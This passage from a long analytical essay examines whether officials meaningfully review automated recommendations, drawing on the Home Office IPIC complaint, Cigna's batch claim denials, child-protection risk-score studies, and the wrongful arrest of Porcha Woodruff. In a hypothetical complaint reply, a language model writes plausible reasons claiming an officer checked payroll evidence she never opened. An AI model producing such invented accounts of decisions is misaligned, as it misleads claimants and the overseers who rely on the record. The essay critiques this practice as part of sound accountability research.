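On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office tool, which reviews the GPS tagging of people on immigration bail. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) argued that the human reviews were not meaningful and that "design nudges" encouraged caseworkers to accept recommendations. The main nudge was that caseworkers had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Another was that an accepted recommendation could be changed for five days and a rejected one for twenty.

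The difference in time limits is the less convincing of these points. Work on an accepted case continues in Atlas, so there may be less need to keep it in IPIC. The extra writing is a more plausible influence on a caseworker with a backlog. Suppose reading a case takes three minutes and explaining a rejection takes two more. A caseworker who rejects everything then gets through 12 cases an hour, and one who accepts everything gets through 20. (The times are invented.)

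The complaint also criticised the guidance. Before detaining someone, an official must weigh how long removal is likely to take, the risk the person poses to the public, and any vulnerabilities. The training materials told caseworkers to check other systems but did not explain which information to look for or how to weigh it. Later quality checks were sometimes limited to "dip sampling", in which officials look at selected cases.

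Privacy International found some support in the Home Office's evaluation of an IPIC pilot, which noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with previous systems. This could mean that caseworkers were deferring to IPIC, or that its recommendations were better. The evaluation also found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, so requiring a reason evidently does not ensure that the record explains the rejection.

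Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office used the tagging tool in all cases, it carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews and ended electronic monitoring in only 0.9% of them, or about 16. Privacy International treated this as evidence of defective human oversight. But the tool could recommend only that a person keep an ankle tag or move to a handheld device, and the review forms had no standard section for ending monitoring. The low figure may therefore reflect the choices on the form more than how carefully officials read the files. It still counts against the Home Office, because the department designed the form.

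The Home Office's fullest published answer on IPIC predates the complaint. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the department's position that staff review every recommendation, have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and are encouraged to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate. The Home Office also said that IPIC only prioritises cases for action, and that accepting a recommendation does not itself cause the action because staff still have to enter it in the core casework systems.

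If so, an investigator should also ask for the casework system entry, which may contain reasons that IPIC does not. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. It did not observe caseworkers or measure how they reviewed recommendations.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the complaint, and included no reply from the Home Office. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International said it wants an enforcement notice that stops the department from processing data through both tools, or at least makes it comply with the law. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* listed no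 outcome. The ICO's later reprimand of the Home Office concerned the border records system, not IPIC.

The two sides are more compatible than they may seem, because staff can have a duty to check every case and a tool that makes it easier to skip the check. Finding out whether the duty or the tool has more effect would require testing whether caseworkers notice bad recommendations.

### When disagreement leads to an inquiry

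Disagreeing has more serious consequences under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, in which a model drafts rulings and referees sign or revise them. An IPIC caseworker who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation, while a Nevada referee who rejects a draft sets off the agency inquiry that Pasquale describes.

The inquiry has a legitimate use, because disagreements can reveal faults in the model, but it misses the errors that referees don't notice. Suppose the model makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 appeals, and referees correct 20 of them and approve everything else. The agency investigates those 20 and learns nothing about the other 80. If it also investigated 100 of the 980 approved rulings at random, it could expect to find about eight of the missed errors. If it sampled disagreements in the same way, instead of investigating all of them, referees would face the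 same chance of scrutiny whether or not they agreed with the model.

Nevada's signed rulings could also make a review look more careful than it was. An acceptance in IPIC obviously lacks reasons, but a ruling drafted by a model includes several paragraphs of them even if the referee spent a minute on the appeal and changed nothing.

### Cigna's batches and the rules on individual review

The best-known figures on how quickly people can sign come from Cigna, a private American health insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that, for certain claims, Cigna's software compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company accepted for that condition. When they did not match, a company doctor signed off on the refusal, often in a batch. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than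 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. It said the process helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't prevent anyone from getting care. A patient whose claim was denied could still be billed for that treatment.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim can hide some careful reviews, but not many. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each of just 3,000 claims, or 1%, they would have used up all 100 hours. Their signatures may have been good evidence of who refused the claims and of their medical qualifications, but they were no evidence that a doctor had considered a particular patient.

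Some states have since made rules about individual review. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary, and an insurer may not leave that decision to an AI tool. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which includes nurses and colleagues as well as software.

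Both laws seem to rule out approving fifty refusals with one click. They are harder to enforce against a doctor who opens each claim for ten seconds and agrees with the software. "Individually" and "independent" describe how a person thinks, so a regulator would need records of what the doctor opened and for how long, or a test of whether the doctor notices mistakes. The laws apply to insurers, but a benefits agency that promised its claimants an individual review would have the same difficulty proving that it had kept that promise.

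### Signed police reports and the drafts behind them

California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police reports written wholly or partly with AI to disclose the AI use. The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio recordings went into the report.

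Only the signed version of a software-drafted report counts as the officer's statement. Signing it means more than clicking "approve", because the officer vouches for particular facts. If one of them is false, the officer can hardly reply that the software only made a suggestion.

Suppose a body camera records a bystander shouting "I'll kill you", the software drafting the police report attributes the words to the suspect, and the officer signs the draft unchanged. A defence lawyer who has the recording, the first draft and the signed report can show that the software made the error and the officer did not correct it. With only the signed report, the lawyer could not tell whether the officer had misheard, lied or never read the sentence.

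Edits are evidence in the officer's favour. If the officer changed "the suspect" to "a man behind the suspect", someone was paying attention to that sentence. An unedited draft is ambiguous, because the officer may have read it and found nothing to correct. The first draft is also the only one the law requires the agency to keep, so there may be no way to tell the order of the officer's changes or whether someone else suggested them. Even so, a benefits department could easily do something similar by keeping the AI's recommendation alongside the official's final decision.

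### What an acceptance rate proves

Investigators can learn little about an official's habits from a single sign-off, so they may look at how often the official agrees with the system. They can't interpret that rate without knowing how accurate the system is.

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant had undeclared income. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, and *h* the share in which the official would be right without the tool. If their errors are independent, they are both right in *ah* of the cases. They are both wrong in (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), and they then agree as well, because there is only one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. So they agree at the rate:

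*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If the tool and the official judge independently and each is right 90% of the time, they agree in 82% of cases (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If each is right 99% of the time, they agree in 98% of cases. To agree 99% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time, which few benefits departments could claim. In Ms Rowe's department, where only 60% of high-band flags are correct, an officer who judged 90% of claims correctly by herself would accept about 58% of the flags.

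An official who agrees 99% of the time with a tool that is 90% accurate has probably deferred to it. Whether or not the errors are independent, she has certainly missed most of the tool's mistakes. In 1,000 cases the tool makes 100 mistakes and she departs from it ten times, so she lets at least 90 mistakes through, even if she is right all ten times.

A high acceptance rate is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that an official failed to think. The official and the tool may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same false data. If an employer reports the wrong pay, an official can read the payroll record carefully and reach the same wrong conclusion as the software. A department that disciplined officials because of a high acceptance rate would therefore punish some careful ones for errors in the records.

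A low agreement rate does not prove that an official is careful, either. An official who decided every case by tossing a coin would agree with the tool about half the time. If managers treated disagreement as a sign of diligence, staff could appear diligent by rejecting a few recommendations a week at random, which would harm some claimants.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency can measure an official's attention more directly by mixing cases with deliberately wrong recommendations into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

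Suppose an official receives 30 planted errors and catches none. If her true catch rate were 10%, she would have about a 4% chance of missing all 30 (0.9 to the power of 30). The agency can therefore be 95% confident that she catches fewer than about 10% of such errors. The exact limit is 9.5%, and three divided by the number of planted errors closely approximates it. If she caught three of the 30, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so the agency can use a test of this size to identify someone who catches almost nothing, but not to rank officials.

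The planted errors have to be discoverable, so the agency could first give them to experienced staff with plenty of time. If those staff catch 27 out of 30 and officials in their normal working conditions catch none, the errors were discoverable and something about the work kept officials from finding them. The agency could then give the same officials more time and see what changes. The behavioural studies of how officials use recommendations vary similar conditions.

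It should also include some correct recommendations on equally difficult files, so that an official can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The cases should be invented or long closed, and the agency must make sure no planted suspension can stop anyone's payments.

Testing thirty officials on one error each would measure the office's average catch rate but reveal almost nothing about Ms Rowe. Even a thorough test of Ms Rowe would not establish what she did on the night she suspended Mr Osei. She may have read his file even if she misses most errors, or been tired that night even if she usually catches them. The test is most useful to the department, because if its officials catch hardly any errors, it can no longer describe their reviews as a safeguard.

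### Reasons that a model writes afterwards

Suppose Mr Osei complains, and the department uses a language model to draft a reply from his file. The model writes that "the officer considered the payroll evidence, noted a discrepancy of £1,140 and concluded that suspension was proportionate". The discrepancy was real, and a careful officer might have reasoned this way. But Ms Rowe never opened the payroll record, and nobody asked her about proportionality. The reply proves only that someone could have given reasons for the suspension.

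The department could show this by giving the model the same file and prompting it to justify leaving Mr Osei's benefit in payment. It would probably produce an equally fluent paragraph about the late return, the word "probable" and the hardship of losing a means-tested income. If the model can produce a justification for either decision, its justification for one of them is not evidence of why the official made it.

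If a model drafts reasons before the decision, they can fairly count as Ms Rowe's own if she reads them, checks the record, corrects any errors and then suspends the benefit. Officials have long signed letters that their colleagues drafted. The log therefore needs to show who or what wrote the reasons, when, and what the official changed before the action took effect. If she approves the draft without reading it, the reasons are not hers, even though they predate the decision.

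Standard wording raises the same doubt even when no language model is involved. According to Privacy International, the forms for the Home Office's GPS tagging reviews included ready-made text stating that the tool had already considered proportionality. An official who signed one would have put their name to a judgment that the form attributed to the software.

American courts distrust reasons given after a decision. In *SEC v Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), a case about a motorway through a Memphis park, the Court refused to rely on statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit. Reasons that a model writes after a complaint should carry no more weight, however well they fit the file.

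### Questioning the official

American courts rarely let anyone question an official directly about what she was thinking when she made a decision. The leading case is *United States v Morgan* (1941), a later decision in the dispute over rates at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court had let the businesses question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he reached his decision, including how much of the record he had studied and how he had consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. It compared him to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about the thinking behind a judgment.

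This rule is sensible, because without it every losing party could question senior officials, who would have little time for anything else and might stop discussing cases frankly with their staff. But it is awkward to combine with the principle from the 1936 *Morgan* case that the one who decides must hear. A party is entitled to a decision-maker who considers the evidence, but usually cannot ask whether the decision-maker did so.

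*Overton Park* allowed some exceptions. If officials made formal findings at the time, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them. If they made none, the court may require them to explain the decision, because there may be no other way to review it. An agency therefore has a reason to attach findings to every decision, and language models can draft them with very little effort. These findings could protect officials from questions about thousands of cases they did not read.

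Courts sometimes look behind the stated reasons for a decision. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), challengers obtained internal documents and testimony about a plan to ask about citizenship in the census, and the Supreme Court found that the official reason was contrived. A benefits claimant would struggle to assemble evidence like that. A log showing that an official approved 600 suspensions in ten minutes would help, and a court could read it without asking anyone about their thoughts. It is less certain whether a judge would order the agency to hand over the log and would treat such haste as improper behaviour.

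The *Morgan* rule limits what happens in court. It does not prevent a manager or internal investigator from interviewing an official, though employment rules may affect how they do it. In Mr Osei's case, an investigator could ask Ms Rowe whether she opened the payroll record and then compare her answer with the program's log.

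## How officials use automated recommendations in practice

The payroll program's log could show that Ms Rowe never opened Mr Osei's record, but not why. She may have trusted the flag, already suspected claimants like him, or had too many other files to get through. Researchers have studied this behaviour in experiments and in working agencies. Their results matter for accountability because an agency that relies on its officials to catch a system's errors assumes that people in that position usually can.

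### Telling over-reliance from other habits

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that automation bias, or following a recommendation without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. An official makes an omission error by missing a problem that the system did not flag, and a commission error by acting on a wrong recommendation despite contradictory information. If Ms Rowe suspended Mr Osei's benefit because she trusted the flag, she made a commission error.

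Selective adherence means following a recommendation mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. An official who distrusts young men might accept every flag against them and carefully check the flags against everyone else. Algorithm aversion means rejecting good advice because it comes from an automated system, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

An acceptance rate is not enough to distinguish these habits. An investigator would need to know what the official thought before seeing the recommendation, and whether the recommendation was right. Suppose Ms Rowe reads 100 closed files and writes down her view of each before the recommendation appears. The recommendation contradicts her in 40 files, of which the system is right in 20 and she is right in the other 20. The table shows how often she might change her mind (the figures are invented).

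| Habit | When the system is right (20 files) | When the system is wrong (20 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 19 | 18 |
| Algorithm aversion | 1 | 1 |
| Selective adherence | 1 | 1 |
| Careful use | 16 | 3 |

Algorithm aversion and selective adherence look the same here, because in both cases the official sticks to her own view. They differ in the 60 files where the recommendation matches her view. If she is averse to the system, the match makes no difference to her. If she adheres selectively, she would take the match as confirmation and open fewer documents than on similar files without a recommendation.

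### Advice that matches what officials already think

In two experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from an expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

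This design tests whether people trust software more than they trust other people. It would miss someone who defers too readily to both, even though deferring to both is just as bad for a claimant.

Police officers also seem to prefer advice that confirms their views. In an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. This is reassuring when the system is wrong and the officer's intuition is sound, but a prejudiced officer will reject fair advice that could have corrected the prejudice.

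Training may reduce over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less susceptible to automation bias. The two groups differ in more than their training, so the comparison does not show how much a course would help a benefits officer. The paper also finds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. A department that warns its staff about bad flags would therefore still have to check whether staff were rejecting good ones.

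### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child-protection hotline in August 2016. Call screeners decide whether to send an investigator to a reported family. The score runs from 1 to 20 and draws on two models, one estimating the chance that a child will be placed outside the home and the other the chance of another report. The screener sees the highest result for any child in the family. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

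Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the models received false information and screeners saw wrong scores. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The fault gave researchers a rare opportunity, because no agency could ethically have shown staff false scores about real children as an experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

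Screeners paid attention to the score. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but chose different families. After the launch, they investigated 71% of families whose recalculated score would have qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

The screeners also departed from the score at times. They investigated only 66% of the families that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. The difference between wrongly scored families and the others was larger when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into these underrated families led to services, compared with 15% for the others in that range.

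These results are good evidence that officials don't always defer to a system, but they don't show that screeners recognised false scores. Screeners could still see the correct family history in the county's records and hear what the caller said. They may simply have given this information more weight than the score.

The results are also less encouraging for someone like Mr Osei, whom a system has wrongly flagged. Except among the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected scores that were too high. Even in the mandatory group, 57% of the wrongly labelled families got an investigation. That is not an error rate, because some may have needed one for other reasons, but a person with a false label could hardly count on a screener to remove its effect.

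De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did as well as they did because they had the original data, had time to inspect it, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. An official who starts work after a system's launch may never learn to decide without it. The study was retrospective, so it could not test how much any of these conditions contributed.

### A score that rarely changed the decision

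Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a similar score and randomly gave some teams of caseworkers access to it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports about children. The teams with access reached an initial view, looked at the score and then made a final decision, so the researchers could see what the score changed.

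They found only two cases in which a high score changed the final decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered a child's unexplained lacerations after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a team uneasy about leaving an allegation of sexual abuse, and they alerted colleagues already dealing with the child. Both changes led to more intervention. Teams may find a high score hard to ignore because nobody wants to be the person who missed an abused child.

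Scores in the middle of the range had little influence. A caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another considered such scores useless because the team had to either investigate or not. When a score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers welcomed it and moved on, and the researchers never heard anyone question it. When a score disagreed, caseworkers looked for reasons why it was wrong, which resembles selective adherence.

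Some of the caseworkers' reasons were sound. The model used a family's past records but not the new report, so its score could not reflect a recent injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. Others were guesses. Caseworkers assumed a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

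Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between higher scores and more investigations. The estimated effect on the log-odds of an investigation was −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −0.10 to 0.06, so a score ten points higher could go with anything from a 60% fall in the odds to an 80% rise. The transcripts are therefore better evidence that teams seldom changed their minds than the regression is.

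The transcripts come from one county, soon after the launch, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts also don't show whether caseworkers who dismissed a score had caught an error. One team dismissed a score of 19 because the child was not malnourished and had soap to wash with. That decision may have spared the family a needless visit or left the child in danger.

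### Better decisions without closer adherence

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in another American child-protection agency, where teams of about five people decided which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's removal into foster care. Teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to find out what happened to the children.

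Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. A wider index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change, but the improvement included the worst cases. The teams investigated more children who were at risk of harm and fewer who were doing well, without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores.

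The gains may have come from a change in what teams discussed. The meeting notes show that when teams had the score, they spent more of their discussion on matters it did not cover, such as family structure and changes in a family's circumstances. The score may have saved them from searching through old records, leaving more time for the new allegation. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

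An auditor who judged these teams by how often they followed the score would have missed the benefit. This may also help reconcile the trial with the Douglas County transcripts, because a score can change what people discuss without anyone saying they have changed their mind. A randomised comparison can detect that influence even when a transcript does not show it.

Grimon and Mills estimate that people using the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. They also found signs of smaller disparities in harm between groups of children, but these estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial tested whether teams made better use of a generally informative score, not whether one official working alone would catch a wrong one.

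### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that policymakers have relied on human oversight without evidence that it works. Of the 41 policy documents he reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made by a system alone, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. All are based on the assumption that a person can correct the system's mistakes, which Green thinks most research contradicts.

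There is evidence that officials both defer to automated recommendations and override them in harmful ways. London police using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

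Green thinks oversight is often harder than the work it replaces. An agency adopts a system because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to identify the bad predictions. He also points to a contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a reoffending score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score, but a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

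Green also objects to how blame is assigned. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief called it "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible. He concludes from this and similar cases that agencies should have to justify a system before they use it, instead of relying on the person at the end of the process.

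The child-protection studies weaken Green's empirical claim but don't refute it. He acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many errors, but treats them as an exception. The trial by Grimon and Mills is stronger evidence against his claim, because it measured children's injuries in a working agency and found that people with a score made better decisions. But neither study shows that officials will reliably notice a wrong recommendation, as many of the policies he criticises assume.

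### When an override helps

Part of the disagreement comes from how accurate the system is. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an official working alone would be right in 900. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 140 cases. The system is right in 95 of them and the official in 45. If she always prefers her own answer, she corrects 45 mistakes but introduces 95 new ones, so her overrides make the results worse even though she is competent.

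In Ms Rowe's department, only 60% of high-band flags are correct. If the same official reviewed 1,000 of these flags, she would disagree with 420 and be right about 360 of those, so her overrides would greatly improve the results. Under these assumptions, an official who always follows her own view improves the results only if she is more accurate than the system. She can do better than this if she limits her overrides to cases where she has information the system lacked, such as the late filing date on Mr Osei's payroll return.

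The type of question matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly dealt with diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly dealt with forecasts of what people will do. Whether Mr Osei had undeclared earnings in June is closer to diagnosis, so Green's point about asking people to correct predictions they could not make themselves applies less to Ms Rowe than to a judge using a reoffending score. But whether two faces match also has a knowable answer, and the police in London and Detroit still got it wrong.

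### Explanations, training and the prospect of questions

The evidence that explaining a system's output helps officials is poor, though agencies often propose it. The Dutch police experiment found no effect of explanations on trust. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which greater transparency made it harder to detect a model's errors. Most of these experiments predate current language models, and their explanations may have been unhelpful.

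Allegheny's screen showed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have helped screeners find the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. Ms Rowe would probably benefit more from a prompt to check the filing date than from a list of the factors behind the score. A department could test this by comparing the two on files with known errors.

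Green considers it promising to ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the recommendation. Douglas County's teams worked roughly this way, which may be one reason they deferred so little. However, people who have already committed to a view may defend it against good advice. Training also helps somewhat, but according to Green it does not eliminate automation bias, even when people are explicitly told to verify the output.

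Accountability may make officials check recommendations more carefully. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and considered more information, which reduced automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar result. This is a practical reason to hold officials accountable even when much of the fault lies elsewhere. But the effect depends on what officials expect to explain. If managers question only rejected recommendations, as the design of IPIC and Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals encourage them to, accountability could make officials more likely to accept recommendations.

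### Workload and targets

An official also needs enough time to act on a doubt. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, and *Computer Says No* reports that lowering people's mental workload reduces it. In Douglas County, teams of several people spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. In the version of Ms Rowe's job with forty seconds per file, she has about one-eighteenth of that time and nobody to consult, so it would be unwise to infer from the Douglas County results that she would resist a bad recommendation.

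Targets can have the same effect even when officials have enough time. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, software used in American health insurance to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Staff reportedly had targets for keeping patients' stays close to the estimate. Patients' families have sued the insurer UnitedHealth over the software, and the company denies that it determines coverage. Such targets would give staff a reason to follow the estimate, though the allegations do not prove that they caused any particular refusal.

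In this invented example, a case manager has 100 patients, the software estimates a 20-day stay for each, and her total must stay within 5% of the estimated total. She can therefore approve 100 extra days in total. If five patients each need 20 days more than estimated, they use up the allowance. When a sixth needs a longer stay, she must shorten somebody else's, refuse the extension or miss her target. She may recognise every error in the estimates and still be unable to correct the sixth without a penalty.

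The target would also distort evidence of the software's accuracy. If the company later compared the estimates with patients' actual stays, they would match closely because staff had made them match. A manager could then cite this apparent accuracy as a reason to keep the target. An investigator would learn more from the target than from the case manager's acceptance rate, which mainly measures how well she followed instructions.

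### Advice from language models

Some officials already use language models without telling their employers. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other professionals about AI in the UK public sector between June and August 2025. Participants reported that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and entering sensitive case notes into it. One said a council's traffic to ChatGPT had grown by well over a thousand users a month. Interviews cannot show how much those staff relied on the answers.

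Most methods for studying reliance on AI fail when officials use it secretly. The council has no record of the recommendation, so it cannot check whether the official followed or changed it. In the file, the decision looks like unaided professional judgement. If the recommendation was wrong, the official alone will appear to have made the mistake, and the council will not learn that other officials may have received the same recommendation.

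The studies of risk scores may also be a poor guide to how officials respond to a language model. Douglas County's caseworkers could dismiss a score because the model behind it had not used the new report. They could not dismiss a language model's recommendation for that reason if the model had read the report and discussed the injury, the divorce and the parent's sobriety. Eiermann and colleagues suggest further research on tools that analyse the descriptions in such reports.

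A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, and research on explanations suggests that these could increase an official's trust in a wrong answer. But the official can also ask the model what evidence would count against its recommendation, which she cannot do with a numerical score. An agency would have to test how its staff behave with the particular tool. A good test would be to plant errors in the tool's output and see whether staff notice them, because fluent but false summaries are easy to prepare.

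How much staff rely on a system may change with experience. People who see a system repeat a mistake tend to rely on it less, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. But Green warns that if a system is usually right, staff may lose practice at the work it has taken over. A test in a system's first month could therefore misrepresent how the same office will work two years later.

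### Errors an official can and cannot catch

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer's ability to correct errors depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

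Mr Osei's late payroll return meets all three conditions if Ms Rowe has ten minutes and can ask him for evidence. The Allegheny results suggest that experienced officials who have good records to consult can use them to depart from a recommendation, so it is reasonable to expect her to look at his case.

A department cannot reasonably expect an officer to catch nearly every error, even under good conditions. Allegheny's screeners had the original records and long experience, and they still investigated most of the families that were mistakenly given the mandatory label. If a department knows that four in ten flags are wrong, it should expect even careful officers to approve many wrongful suspensions. A single missed error is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, unless the file shows that the officer ignored something obvious.

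Officials are even less able to notice a fault that affects many cases. Allegheny's screeners made better decisions about individual families than they would have by following the incorrect scores, but the fault in the database continued. Each screener could see that a score looked odd for one family, but somebody had to compare the inputs across many referrals to discover that zeros were replacing real data.

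## Whether reliance on a recommendation excuses the official

Even when an official could have caught an error, she may reply that she was entitled to rely on the recommendation. In Ms Rowe's case, the defence would be:

1. My employer approved the tool.
2. My employer told me to use it.
3. Nothing in the file warned me that the recommendation was wrong.
4. I therefore acted reasonably in following it.

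This defence is respectable, because officials rely on colleagues, laboratories and official records all the time, and an agency whose staff rechecked everything would decide very few cases. But the first three statements may be false, and even if they are true, the fourth does not quite follow, since the official may have seen no warning only because she did not look.

Approval shows that someone judged the tool good enough for a particular purpose. A department that approves a score for choosing which claims to examine has not approved it as proof of undeclared income. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" in which an agency would record each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Ms Rowe could use such a document to show what her department had approved. But if she also read in it that four in ten high-band flags were wrong, she could no longer treat approval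 as a reason to trust a flag without checking it.

Many agencies state in writing that officials who are told to use a tool don't have to follow its recommendations. Police forces commonly warn officers that a face-recognition match is only a lead. In a letter about Maryland's policy, the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, wrote that police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests based on false matches. An officer who ignores the warning has a poor excuse, but so does a department that keeps issuing the same warning after it has failed several times.

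The third premise fails if the file contains contrary evidence, and it is weaker if the official skipped an easy check. The more harm a check could prevent, the more effort the official can be expected to put into it. If Ms Rowe spent two minutes on the payroll record for each of ten high-band flags, she could expect to prevent about four wrongful suspensions, provided that the records revealed the errors. The checks would take twenty minutes in total, or five minutes per suspension prevented, which is very little to ask.

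### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

Courts do not necessarily require that much. In January 2023 a man in Detroit reported that someone had taken his car at gunpoint. He had spent part of the day with a woman he had just met, and police suspected her of helping the robber. When a woman returned his phone to a petrol station, Detective LaShauntia Oliver took stills from the station's video and requested a face-recognition search.

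According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the search produced 73 candidates, which an analyst narrowed down to Porcha Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. There was no evidence of how the first analyst had made that choice. The image was not high-definition, and the woman in it wore a hat that hid her forehead and eyebrows.

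The victim then picked Woodruff from a set of photographs. He said he had recognised her after spending hours with the suspect, and Detective Oliver asked whether he was sure. Another detective had prepared the lineup, using an eight-year-old police photograph of Woodruff.

Oliver also had reasons for doubt. The victim believed the woman had drugged him, which made his memory less reliable. A man police had caught driving the stolen car called the woman "Trinidad" and said they were Facebook friends, which gave police another way to look for her. Woodruff's criminal history report mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, but Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video.

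Oliver wrote the request for an arrest warrant on 4 February. A police captain and a prosecutor approved it, and a magistrate signed the warrant. Twelve days later, officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. As soon as Oliver saw her, she realised that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video.

Oliver told her superior, who advised her to keep the questioning short. She tried to reach the prosecutor, and she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, so Oliver had no power to end the process she had started. Woodruff left custody that evening and went to hospital with contractions, and the charges lasted until 7 March.

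### What the court required of the detective

Woodruff sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, among other claims. The city left the case by agreement in November 2024, so Oliver was the only remaining defendant. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver without a trial.

The judge ruled that Oliver could be liable for false arrest even though other officers had made the arrest. Oliver had led the investigation and written the sworn statement behind the warrant, which was enough personal involvement for the claim.

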